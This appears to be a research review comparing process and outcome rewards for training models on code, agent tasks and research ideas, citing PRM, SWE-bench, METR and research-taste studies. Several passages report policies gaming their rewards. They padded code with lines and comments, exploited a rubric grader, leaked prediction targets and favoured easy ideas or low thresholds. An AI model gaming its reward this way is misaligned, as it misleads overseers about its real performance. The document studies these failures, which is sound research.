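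| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | `root = isqrt(n)` | `root = isqrt(abs(n))` | `root = isqrt(abs(n))` |
| Second line | `return root*root == n` | `return root*root == n` | `return root*root == abs(n)` |
| Result for 16 | True | True | True |
| Result for 15 | False | False | False |
| Result for −16 | error | False | True |

Only version 2 is right. Version 3 has the same first line as version 2, so a labeller can't tell whether that line is part of a mistake until the second line is written. The first line of version 1 is definitely a mistake, because no later line can prevent the error. But if the tests include only 15 and 16, all three versions pass, and labels based on test results would mark every line as correct.

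### Line rewards computed from tests

*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared test rewards alone with test rewards plus a score for each line. All the labels were hard rollout labels, generated automatically. A binary search found the first bad line, using 20 completions by the policy at each step.

They trained two models of similar size on about 30,000 programming problems with PPO, which uses a critic. The PRM could supply line rewards, serve as the critic's starting point, or do both. These are the shares of 612 LiveCodeBench problems that each policy solved in a single attempt:

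| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None, tests only | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Starting point for the critic | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Line rewards | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

The full method solved about 16 more problems with Qwen and 10 more with Doubao-Lite. Most of Qwen's gain came from the better critic, which does not change the reward. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that better algorithms can close much of the gap between outcome and process rewards.

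The PRM's training data mattered as much as the PRM itself. When Dai and colleagues trained the PRM on all the data they had collected, Doubao-Lite solved only 26.9 per cent of the problems, fewer than with tests alone. It reached the 29.8 per cent in the table when they restricted the data to failed programs with a beginning from which at least one completion succeeded. They compared these training sets on LiveCodeBench itself, so the best result may be slightly inflated.

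The policy also learned to exploit the line rewards. It first wrote extra lines, so the team divided each reward by the number of lines. It could still raise its reward by writing comments, which are easier to write than working code, so the team gave comments a label of zero. They also cut the PRM's weight to a tenth once a program passed its tests. With these corrections, the PRM helped with programs longer than 100 tokens and made little difference or did slight harm with shorter ones.

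Other teams also label lines of code without human labellers. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) creates the labels by altering and rewriting lines. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses a compiler, a code-style checker and a language model to penalise particular lines, then spreads each penalty over the neighbouring lines.

### Rating the reasoning before the code

A model can also earn a process reward for the reasoning it writes before its program. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge this reasoning. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and one with a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or a logical gap. The reward model learned to score the better version in each pair higher. It gives a single score to the whole reasoning, so it changes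 the criterion for the feedback but not its frequency.

The policy receives this score only if its program passes every test, a strict form of the outcome gating in the mathematics hybrids. Unlike VeriGate, this method uses the reward model only to rank programs that pass. The policy can therefore learn from a group in which every program passes, which provides no signal under plain GRPO.

These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average covers nine scores on programming tests:

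| Training | Average | LiveCodeBench easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Tests only | 54.9% | 58.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Tests and gated reasoning score | 58.5% | 68.3% | 20.8% | 9.7% |

The reasoning score raised the average almost as much as the tests had, but it did not improve results on hard problems. In one perfect-square problem, the policy trained on tests alone did not account for negative numbers, as in the example above. Its program passed the basic tests but failed a more thorough set. The policy trained with the reasoning score accounted for negative numbers from the start.

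When Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score to the test reward, the reasoning score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps, but the programs stopped improving. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also worked worse than the strict gate.

People only checked the reward model. Two of the researchers inspected pairs of better and worse reasoning, and their agreement was fairly good (Cohen's kappa of 0.77). On the resulting 219 pairs, the reward model picked the better reasoning 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 50 per cent for guessing. Such a weak reward model helped surprisingly much. The gate limits the damage from its errors, and the score may also have favoured brevity, since the policy's answers to LiveCodeBench problems were 23 per cent shorter than after training on tests alone. Training with random scores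 behind the same gate would show how much of the gain depends on judging the reasoning.

### Feedback on an agent's actions

An agent may take tens or hundreds of actions before anyone tests its work, as *SWE-TRACE* (2026) notes, so a pass or fail is weak evidence about how good any one action was. The usual test of such agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a problem report and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, or change to the code. Hidden tests, mostly written by the developers who fixed the original problem, then check the patch.

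*When Agents go Astray* adds step feedback while an agent is working, without training the agent. A language model checks for common inefficiencies, such as repeated searches, loops and failing to stop once the problem is solved, and sends the agent advice. When commercial models gave the advice, the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved rose from 40.0 to 50.6 per cent. Programs supplied this feedback too, guided by a list of error types. The experiment didn't test the feedback as a training reward, and some of the gain may come from a stronger model helping a weaker one.

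Rating an agent's actions is also less useful if most of them are fine. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 16,758 agent runs. In 60 to 69 per cent of the failed runs with two widely used agent programs, the agent found and edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. A labeller who judged only where the agent searched and which functions it changed would approve nearly all the steps in those runs. To find the mistake, the labeller would have to read the edit itself, which takes about as much expertise as reviewing the finished patch.

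### Human step labels for tool use

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, includes human labels for each step. Its 485 questions require several dependent calls to tools such as a web search, a calculator or Python. A language model proposed a plan and then one tool call at a time. Annotators marked each step correct if it was a reasonable action towards the answer. Otherwise, they rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version.

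The annotators had the same tools as the model and worked out the final answer along the way, whereas the DeepMind and OpenAI labellers started from an answer key. The benchmark contains 1,731 of their step labels. Reviewers rechecked every example, and looked once more at the questions where four strong models all disagreed with the official answer.

Each rewritten step can be used to test models as judges, by having them choose between the original model's faulty step and the human correction. GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2, both from 2024 or earlier, each answered about 46 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4 chose the corrected step 60 per cent of the time and Mistral Large 2 73 per cent. A developer who compared only their final answers would have missed this difference.

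Nath and colleagues also compared a PRM with an ORM and found that the PRM's top-ranked attempt was right more often, by 19 per cent for attempts from a base model and 11 per cent for attempts from a fine-tuned one. However, they trained both reward models on synthetic data labelled by a language model and used human labels only for evaluation. The comparison tested selecting finished attempts, not training a policy. None of these programming and tool-use experiments therefore trained a policy on human step ratings.

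### Tests that reject sound code

All the training comparisons above treat passing the tests as success. Dai and colleagues argued that checking intermediate steps matters less in programming than in mathematics, because wrong code is unlikely to pass several tests. Audits of the main benchmarks cast doubt on this reasoning and also found that tests sometimes reject correct code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a sound solution didn't need. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description didn't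 mention.

One problem asks for a diagram tool to account for type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a patch that solves the problem fails if its function has a different name.

Such a test can do harm when it supplies a training reward. Suppose a GRPO group contains eight sound patches and only one, by chance, uses the required name. That patch gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. Training then makes those seven good solutions less likely because they lack a name that the task didn't specify.

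A model may have learned a name that the tests require from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required and correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced it. A model can therefore fail with sound code or pass because it remembers the original fix.

OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem is fine, the 82 faulty ones make up 16 per cent of the 500. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent.

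OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, but the true figure may be higher because the other 445 tasks were not reviewed in the same detail.

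Some of the faulty tests were too easy to pass because they checked too little of the requested feature. The two reviews differed most on this fault, which engineers named as the main one in 9.4 per cent of all tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent. A reviewer can find an excessive demand by reading the test, but has to think about what the feature should do to notice that a test is missing.

The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

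Faulty tests are still a better signal than some alternatives. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared test rewards with rewards for the model's confidence in its own output. With test rewards, the model reached 15.4 per cent accuracy on LiveCodeBench after 100 training steps, while one of the confidence rewards had reduced accuracy to 9.3 per cent by step 200.

### Code that passes and maintainers refuse

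The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge (accept into the code). Their decisions are an expert standard to compare the tests against.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a research organisation that measures AI abilities, reports on 18 tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and found none that a project could merge as it stood. They recorded these faults:

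| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, passing patches had about as many faults as failing ones, though four patches is a very small sample. The staff estimated that each would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task.

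In a later, larger study, METR (2026) had four real maintainers review 296 AI patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems, without telling them who or what had written each patch. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

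The maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate after this adjustment, and 35 points below it without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58 of every 100 attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23, or 33 after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

The maintainers rejected some patches over style and the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR expects better instructions would remove many of the faults, and newer models may also do better.

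METR found little sign that tests were rejecting correct patches, the error that worried OpenAI. Maintainers reviewed some failed patches for 27 problems and found valid work for only one problem. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19 per cent. The studies are also hard to compare, because OpenAI's engineers assessed whether a test could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, which can be wrong even when the test is unfair.

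### What an expert adds to a passed test

METR's adjustment is exact if maintainers accept 68 per cent of good patches and no bad ones. On that assumption, we can estimate how much a maintainer's verdict reveals about a patch that has passed the tests. Maintainers accept about 39 per cent of these patches, so each verdict carries 0.97 bits, by the measure used earlier for step labels. A little over half of that is noise from maintainers' inconsistency, leaving about 0.44 bits about the patch itself. The tests can't distinguish between these patches, because all of them passed.

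The 68 per cent comes from 47 patches and could easily be off by more than ten points. It also shows that expert verdicts are a noisy reward. On average, the same maintainers rated the human patches 90 per cent of the way to acceptable, so a graded score might preserve information that a yes-or-no verdict loses.

Developers don't need an expert to catch everything the maintainers noticed. Automated checks can cover formatting and require documentation. Experts are harder to replace when a patch passes its tests without solving the problem, or when it will be hard for others to maintain.

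In mathematics, a correct answer key rejects very little sound work, apart from answers in a format that the checker can't read. Tests can fail in both directions:

| Automatic check | Sound work it rejects | Unsound work it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Very little | Right answers reached by mistakes that cancel |
| Unit tests | Patches without an unstated name or feature | Incomplete fixes, or fixes that break other code |

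Unfair tests limit what a gated reward can achieve in programming. If a policy receives the expert's rating only when its code passes, the rating can separate good passing patches from bad ones, but a sound patch that fails an unfair test still gets no reward. To correct that error, experts would also have to review some of the failures or check the tests before training begins. Checking the tests would probably take less work, since a policy may attempt the same problem hundreds of times.

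## Training research judgement on expert ratings and on results

Checking an answer against a key or running a unit test takes seconds, while trying a research idea can take months. To repeat Lightman and colleagues' comparison for research, a team would need a set of ideas, each with expert ratings from before anyone tried it and a result measured afterwards. The team would train one model on the ratings and another on the results, then test which better predicts the results of new ideas. None of the closest studies makes this comparison. Most train a model on only one of the two signals, and the one that follows the same ideas from rating to execution doesn't train a model.

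The studies use these signals:

| Signal | Who or what decides | What they assess |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of an idea | A few experts | A written proposal |
| Journal tier | Editors and reviewers | A finished paper |
| Citations | Later researchers | A published paper |
| Rubric score | A model with a list of criteria | A written plan |
| Benchmark score | A program | A short experiment |

Only the benchmark score measures a result directly. Journal tiers and citations come after the work is finished, but they still reflect people's opinions of it.

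### Experts' ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' ratings of the same ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. The ideas were for projects in natural language processing. Human experts had written 19 of them, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written 24. Each of 43 researchers received one idea at random within their preferred topics, spent 103 hours on it on average, and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

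| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

A model trained on the first set of ratings would learn to prefer the AI ideas, while one trained on the second would, if anything, learn to prefer the human ones. The human ideas' lead after execution is not significant with only 43 projects, but the AI ideas fell further than the human ideas on all four scores, each time by a statistically significant margin.

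Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how well the method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can look at the experiments. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* gives this as a reason for the change, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. The agent's selection method may also have contributed. It generated 4,000 candidates per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Picking the most impressive of so many proposals favours ideas that look better than they are, much as best-of-N selection with a flawed reward model favours outputs that the model scores too highly.

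For most scores, an idea's rating before execution correlated only weakly with its rating afterwards. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. Disagreement among reviewers explains some of this. If any two reviewers' scores for an idea correlated at 0.3 and each stage averaged four reviews, the two averages would correlate at only 0.63 even if execution did not affect the scores. But random disagreement would not explain why the AI ideas' average scores fell after execution while most of the human ideas' average scores did not change.

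The study shows how much experts' opinions change when they see a measured result, not how well they predict one, because the later scores are still expert ratings. Those scores were also expensive to obtain. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, carrying out one idea cost about $2,660 in wages and bonus, plus computing costs, while reviewing it cost about $210.

### Journal tiers as labels

Journals have already sorted many thousands of papers, so their decisions provide labels that take little effort to collect. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, divided the journals in each of eight fields into four tiers. They reduced each article to a pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without its methods, results, authors or journal. They then trained language models to predict the tier of the journal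 that published it.

Management was the only field in which they also recruited people to judge the pitches. The models trained on 4,479 pitches, and the test used 120 others, 30 from each of four tiers, so random guessing would get 25 per cent right.

| Judge | Right tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (4 billion parameters) | 59.2% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
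| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| Eleven general reasoning models, average | 31.1% |

The votes exclude tied pitches, leaving 89 for the editors and board members and 103 for the junior researchers. The model judged all 120 pitches, so the comparison is not exact.

A journal's tier is itself pooled expert judgement. Editors and reviewers decide which papers a journal publishes, and in management the study's own experts decided which journals belonged in which tier. Gong and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of expert opinion rather than comparing expert opinion with results. The journals' reviewers had read whole papers, while the panel saw only pitches. Unlike the panel, the model had also studied thousands of pitches labelled with the correct tier. The model's lead over the panel suggests that a model can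 learn more from a large record of decisions than from a few new opinions, at least when the test is to predict more decisions of the same kind.

The panel members hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.047. If the raters used all four tiers equally often, two of them would have chosen the same tier about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Gong and colleagues cite an average kappa of 0.17 from 48 earlier studies of peer review. Judges of olympiad proofs agreed far more, with a kappa of about 0.80.

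Much of this disagreement was about the boundaries between tiers. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts a small gap between ratings as less of a disagreement than a large one, was 0.307. The raters therefore had a roughly similar sense of which pitches were better, but different ideas of what a top journal requires. General models also had trouble with the boundaries. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier.

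Comparing pitches in pairs avoids the problem of boundaries between tiers. Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the higher-tier pitch from 76.0 to 84.3 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3 per cent without any such training. The general models were therefore much better at ranking pitches than their four-tier scores suggest. Gong and colleagues didn't give people the paired test, so the editors may also have scored much higher on it than on the four-tier test.

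More raters would not necessarily have improved accuracy. Each pitch received about 21 ratings from junior researchers and about three from editors and board members, yet the majority votes of the two groups were equally accurate. Averaging removes errors that raters make independently, but not errors they share, such as setting the threshold for a top journal too low.

If the top journals in a field publish more work on certain topics, the fine-tuned models may also have learned to guess the tier from a pitch's topic rather than its quality. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would then have done better than chance. But an untrained model might recognise a topic without knowing which tier it indicates, and training on labelled pitches would teach it that. A test on journals absent from the training data would help to separate the two explanations. After training on management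 pitches, GPT-4.1 scored 55.0 per cent in management but averaged 37.9 per cent across the other seven fields, so much of what it learned was specific to management.

Past decisions also go out of date. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on recent papers. The older model overestimated the number of exceptional pitches by about half, probably because competition for places in top journals has grown. Some of the drop may come from its smaller training set of 3,368 pitches.

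Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on these labels may inherit the journals' preference for incremental work and established approaches. It could then score unusual ideas low for the same reason reviewers would, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to avoid such ideas.

The trained models' confidence was a good indicator of whether they were right. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6 per cent across the eight fields. The editors' confidence did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Gong and colleagues propose using the models to sort the clear cases and leaving the uncertain ones to people.

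### Citations as labels

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one had significantly more citations than the other. A judging model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one of the papers. They trained the model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

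These are the results for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters:

| Which paper has | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More citations, mixed fields | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

ICLR is a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. The judge was trained only on citations, so its better predictions of review scores show that experts' ratings and later citations have something in common. But training on one and testing on the other doesn't show which would be the better training signal.

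An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the order of the two was reversed. Under this rule, random guessing would score 25 per cent and always picking the first paper would score zero. Some small models scored near zero before training for this reason, so much of their improvement came from learning to answer consistently. The larger model had less to gain from consistency, but GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the first test without any training on citations, nearly as much as the trained judge.

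Gong and colleagues object to using citations to measure judgement because citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the authors' connections and the journal's prestige. To control for some of these influences, Tong and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges on 541 pairs in which both papers had links to the same faculty member, and on 245 pairs with similar topics. Training still improved the judges by 8 to 12 percentage points. These results make it less likely that the judges merely recognised famous authors or popular topics, although Tong and colleagues accept that other biases in citations remain.

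Even an unbiased citation count measures influence rather than soundness. In one published example, the judge chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm because such algorithms stay useful longer than methods for generating training data. That reasoning may predict citations well, but it does not address whether either paper's claims were true.

Judging papers also differs from judging ideas. An abstract usually reports the result, so the judge can learn to recognise projects that have already succeeded. Someone choosing what to work on doesn't know the result yet. The management pitches were a stricter test in this respect because Gong and colleagues had removed the results.

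Tong and colleagues nevertheless used their judge to train a policy to propose ideas. The policy read a paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. With eight ideas, for example, one that beat five of the other seven would get 5/7, or about 0.71.

Three other models then compared the 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas from before and after training. The trained policy won 81.5 per cent of the comparisons, or 73.0 per cent when its reward came from a judge that had not been trained on citations. If 50 per cent means no improvement, the gain without citation data was about three-quarters as large.

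Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so these figures measure how highly other models rated them. Reviewers in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* also rated the AI ideas highly at first, but the scores fell once researchers carried out the ideas.

### Criteria taken from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, to train models to write research plans. For each of several thousand papers, a language model extracted a research goal and a rubric of ten requirements for a good plan. The model being trained saw only the goal. A copy of the model from before training graded each plan using the rubric, seven general guidelines and a reference solution summarised from the paper.

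A requirement counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of the guidelines, which covered faults such as vagueness, weak justification and unnecessary cost. The reward was

(satisfied requirements / all requirements) − 1 if the plan broke the format rules

A plan that satisfied seven of ten requirements would get 0.7, or −0.3 if it was longer than 750 words. Without a limit, plans grew much longer during training, since a longer plan is likely to cover more requirements.

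This reward gives each plan a single score, built from judgements of the plan's parts. Like a process reward, it measures whether the plan is sound rather than whether it led to a good result. The experts contributed indirectly. They worked out how to do the research described in their paper, and a model turned their account into requirements.

Goel and colleagues had 25 machine learning experts compare plans that a model wrote before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, and each was allotted 45 minutes per pair, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 per cent of comparisons and rated it 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 for the untrained model's. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice.

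| Which plan is better on | Share choosing the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
| Predicted outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The experts expected the new plans to produce better research, but also found them needlessly complicated. Only carrying out the plans could show whether a graduate student would get better results from a more thorough plan or a simpler one. The experts were predicting outcomes, and reviewers of AI ideas had got that kind of forecast wrong in 2025.

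The policy also began to exploit its grader. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, no longer rose with them. The plans had started to include unnecessary details. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They point out that a developer training the most capable models would need human experts for this check, because no stronger model would be available.

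A rubric from a published paper can also favour that paper's solution. One research goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before using a tool. Its rubric required the plan to use trial and error and to decide when to stop by comparing successive versions of the documentation. A good plan that used a different method would lose points.

The experts considered 84 per cent of the rubric requirements necessary, so the rubrics are probably not the main weakness. Grading is less reliable. In the expert study, grades from a jury of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus (Cohen's kappa of 0.297). In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reference solutions, which described completed research, satisfied only 24 per cent of the requirements, while plans by a trained 4-billion-parameter model satisfied 30 per cent. Goel and colleagues attribute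 the low score to vague summaries, so the grade depends heavily on how a plan is written.

### Rewards from executed experiments

Some machine learning experiments are short enough to run automatically during training. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the code and returns a score. They used it on two tasks, which were to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible and to improve on GRPO when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve MATH problems.

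They first used the scores to guide a search without changing the model that proposed ideas. In each round, they gave the model earlier ideas with their scores, and it combined successful ones or proposed something different. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the MATH task reached 69.4 per cent, compared with 48.0 per cent for the original method and 68.8 per cent for the best student in a Stanford course. On the other task, the search reduced training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, still far slower than the best human solution, which took 2.1 minutes.

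Reinforcement learning on the same kind of score was less successful. It raised the average score of ideas from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model but not the best score, which matters more for discovery. The model kept proposing a few easily implemented ideas, and its reasoning became shorter.

Suppose, for example, that a simple idea runs successfully 90 per cent of the time and reaches 50 per cent accuracy, while an ambitious one runs 40 per cent of the time and reaches 65 per cent. If failed runs receive zero reward, the average rewards are 0.45 and 0.26, so training favours the simple idea. But researchers need only one successful run, and ten attempts at the ambitious idea would almost certainly produce one.

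Failed runs are common, and they depend on the model writing the code as well as on the idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully ran 84 per cent of its own ideas for the MATH task, while GPT-5 ran only 42 per cent of the same ideas. An idea may therefore get a low reward because its code was hard to write rather than because the idea was bad.

Measured results did not prevent reward hacking either. During early development, several ideas changed the small language model so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the test so that the model received one word fragment at a time.

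A true result may also hold only under the conditions of the experiment. The best method for the MATH task used carefully tuned settings and a simpler algorithm than GRPO, and Si and colleagues claim only that it is better in that set-up. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) points out that a new learning-rate schedule or data mixture can help one model and harm another. An expert might recognise which results are likely to carry over, but the benchmark score doesn't measure this.

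Running experiments also takes time, so developers want models that predict which ones are worth running. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had existing language models choose among a research agent's candidate solutions. The average score on a set of machine learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the model only read the candidates and earlier results, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments. The agent took about 15 hours to reach the performance it usually reached in 24. Foster and colleagues did not train these models on either expert ratings or results, so the experiment does not show how best to teach a model to make these choices.

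### How well current models choose experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on experiments they had proposed themselves. Each model read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. It predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile it considered them. Two of the models then attempted all 415 experiments.

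Three models audited the results, and two of them also searched for earlier work. The models judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new, but judged that only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers would not have thought of.

The models' rankings were not very useful. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick, but taking the first experiment it had written worked about as well. Models tended to write the obvious experiments first, then rank them highest.

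The models' forecasts were better than guessing. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the experiment passes and 0.64 if it fails. The models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the usual pass rate. A fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals did about as well, so the proposing model's additional reading had not measurably improved its forecasts.

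The study also shows why passing alone would be a poor outcome reward. In one case, four proposals tested whether a model's own errors did more harm than random errors of the same size. Reviewing models judged that all four results supported the claim that they did. Three proposals set the pass threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. A policy rewarded for passing would learn to set low thresholds.

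It would also learn to avoid experiments that might fail, although a failed prediction can be informative. Reviewers thought half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still provided useful evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the less obvious experiments and set stricter thresholds. Only 25 per cent of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

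Kanke had no human ratings to compare with these judgements. The auditors also saw the results before they rated an experiment's value, and they gave higher ratings to experiments that had passed, so their ratings partly measured success.

Earlier work gives little reason to assume that models can replace human raters here. Kanke cites *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), for the finding that model judges matched experts' preferences little better than chance, and *SoundnessBench*, by Ho and colleagues (2026), for a strong bias towards approving proposals. Agents that carry out whole projects also have to decide when they have enough evidence. According to Kanke, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found them weak at this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

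### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Another possible signal is the work that researchers in a field later publish. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025. It then compared the more than 90,000 proposals the models wrote with papers that appeared in 2026. Most of the six were smaller models, not their developers' best.

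A separate model checked whether a proposal and a paper shared the same problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and gave rarer matches more weight. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues measured how often the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals reached only 18 per cent of that level. They often shared a problem with a human paper but rarely its approach. For example, one paper and one proposal both described ways to reduce the time a large model spends loading its parts. The paper's method retrained the component that chooses among the parts, while the proposal's method left the model unchanged and aimed to predict which parts it would need.

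A proposal that matches no paper could still be a good idea that nobody has tried. To check this, eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. These are their average scores out of 100:

| | Overall | Presentation | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 49.5 | 62.5 | 70.7 |
| Proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 58.7 | 54.2 |
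| Proposals that matched no paper | 37.9 | 57.6 | 46.6 |

Reviewers judged the proposals without a match less likely to succeed than the papers, so most were probably not overlooked opportunities. But the comparison favours the papers, because researchers had already done that work and chosen to publish it. The reviewers also suspected that a model had written 86 per cent of the proposals and 39 per cent of the papers, which may have influenced their scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the estimates of their success are only forecasts.

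Matching later papers was quite different from pleasing reviewers. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but received the highest rating of the six models, 46.9. Each rating covers only 16 proposals, but the difference is large. A developer would therefore have favoured different proposals depending on whether they rewarded resemblance to later papers or expert ratings. Without results from the proposals, the developer could not tell whether the favoured ones would have led to better research.

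## Calculating a weight for expert judgement

A developer who has both expert ratings and some measured results can combine them to estimate an idea's true merit. The standard statistical rule for combining noisy measurements of one quantity weights each measurement by its precision, the inverse of its error variance (the average squared error after removing any constant bias). Nobody has measured these variances for research ideas in general, so the numbers below are illustrative.

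### Weighting by precision

Suppose that merit averages 0 across ideas and has a variance of 1. If measurement i has error variance vᵢ, its weight in the best estimate of merit is

(1/vᵢ) / (1 + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + …)

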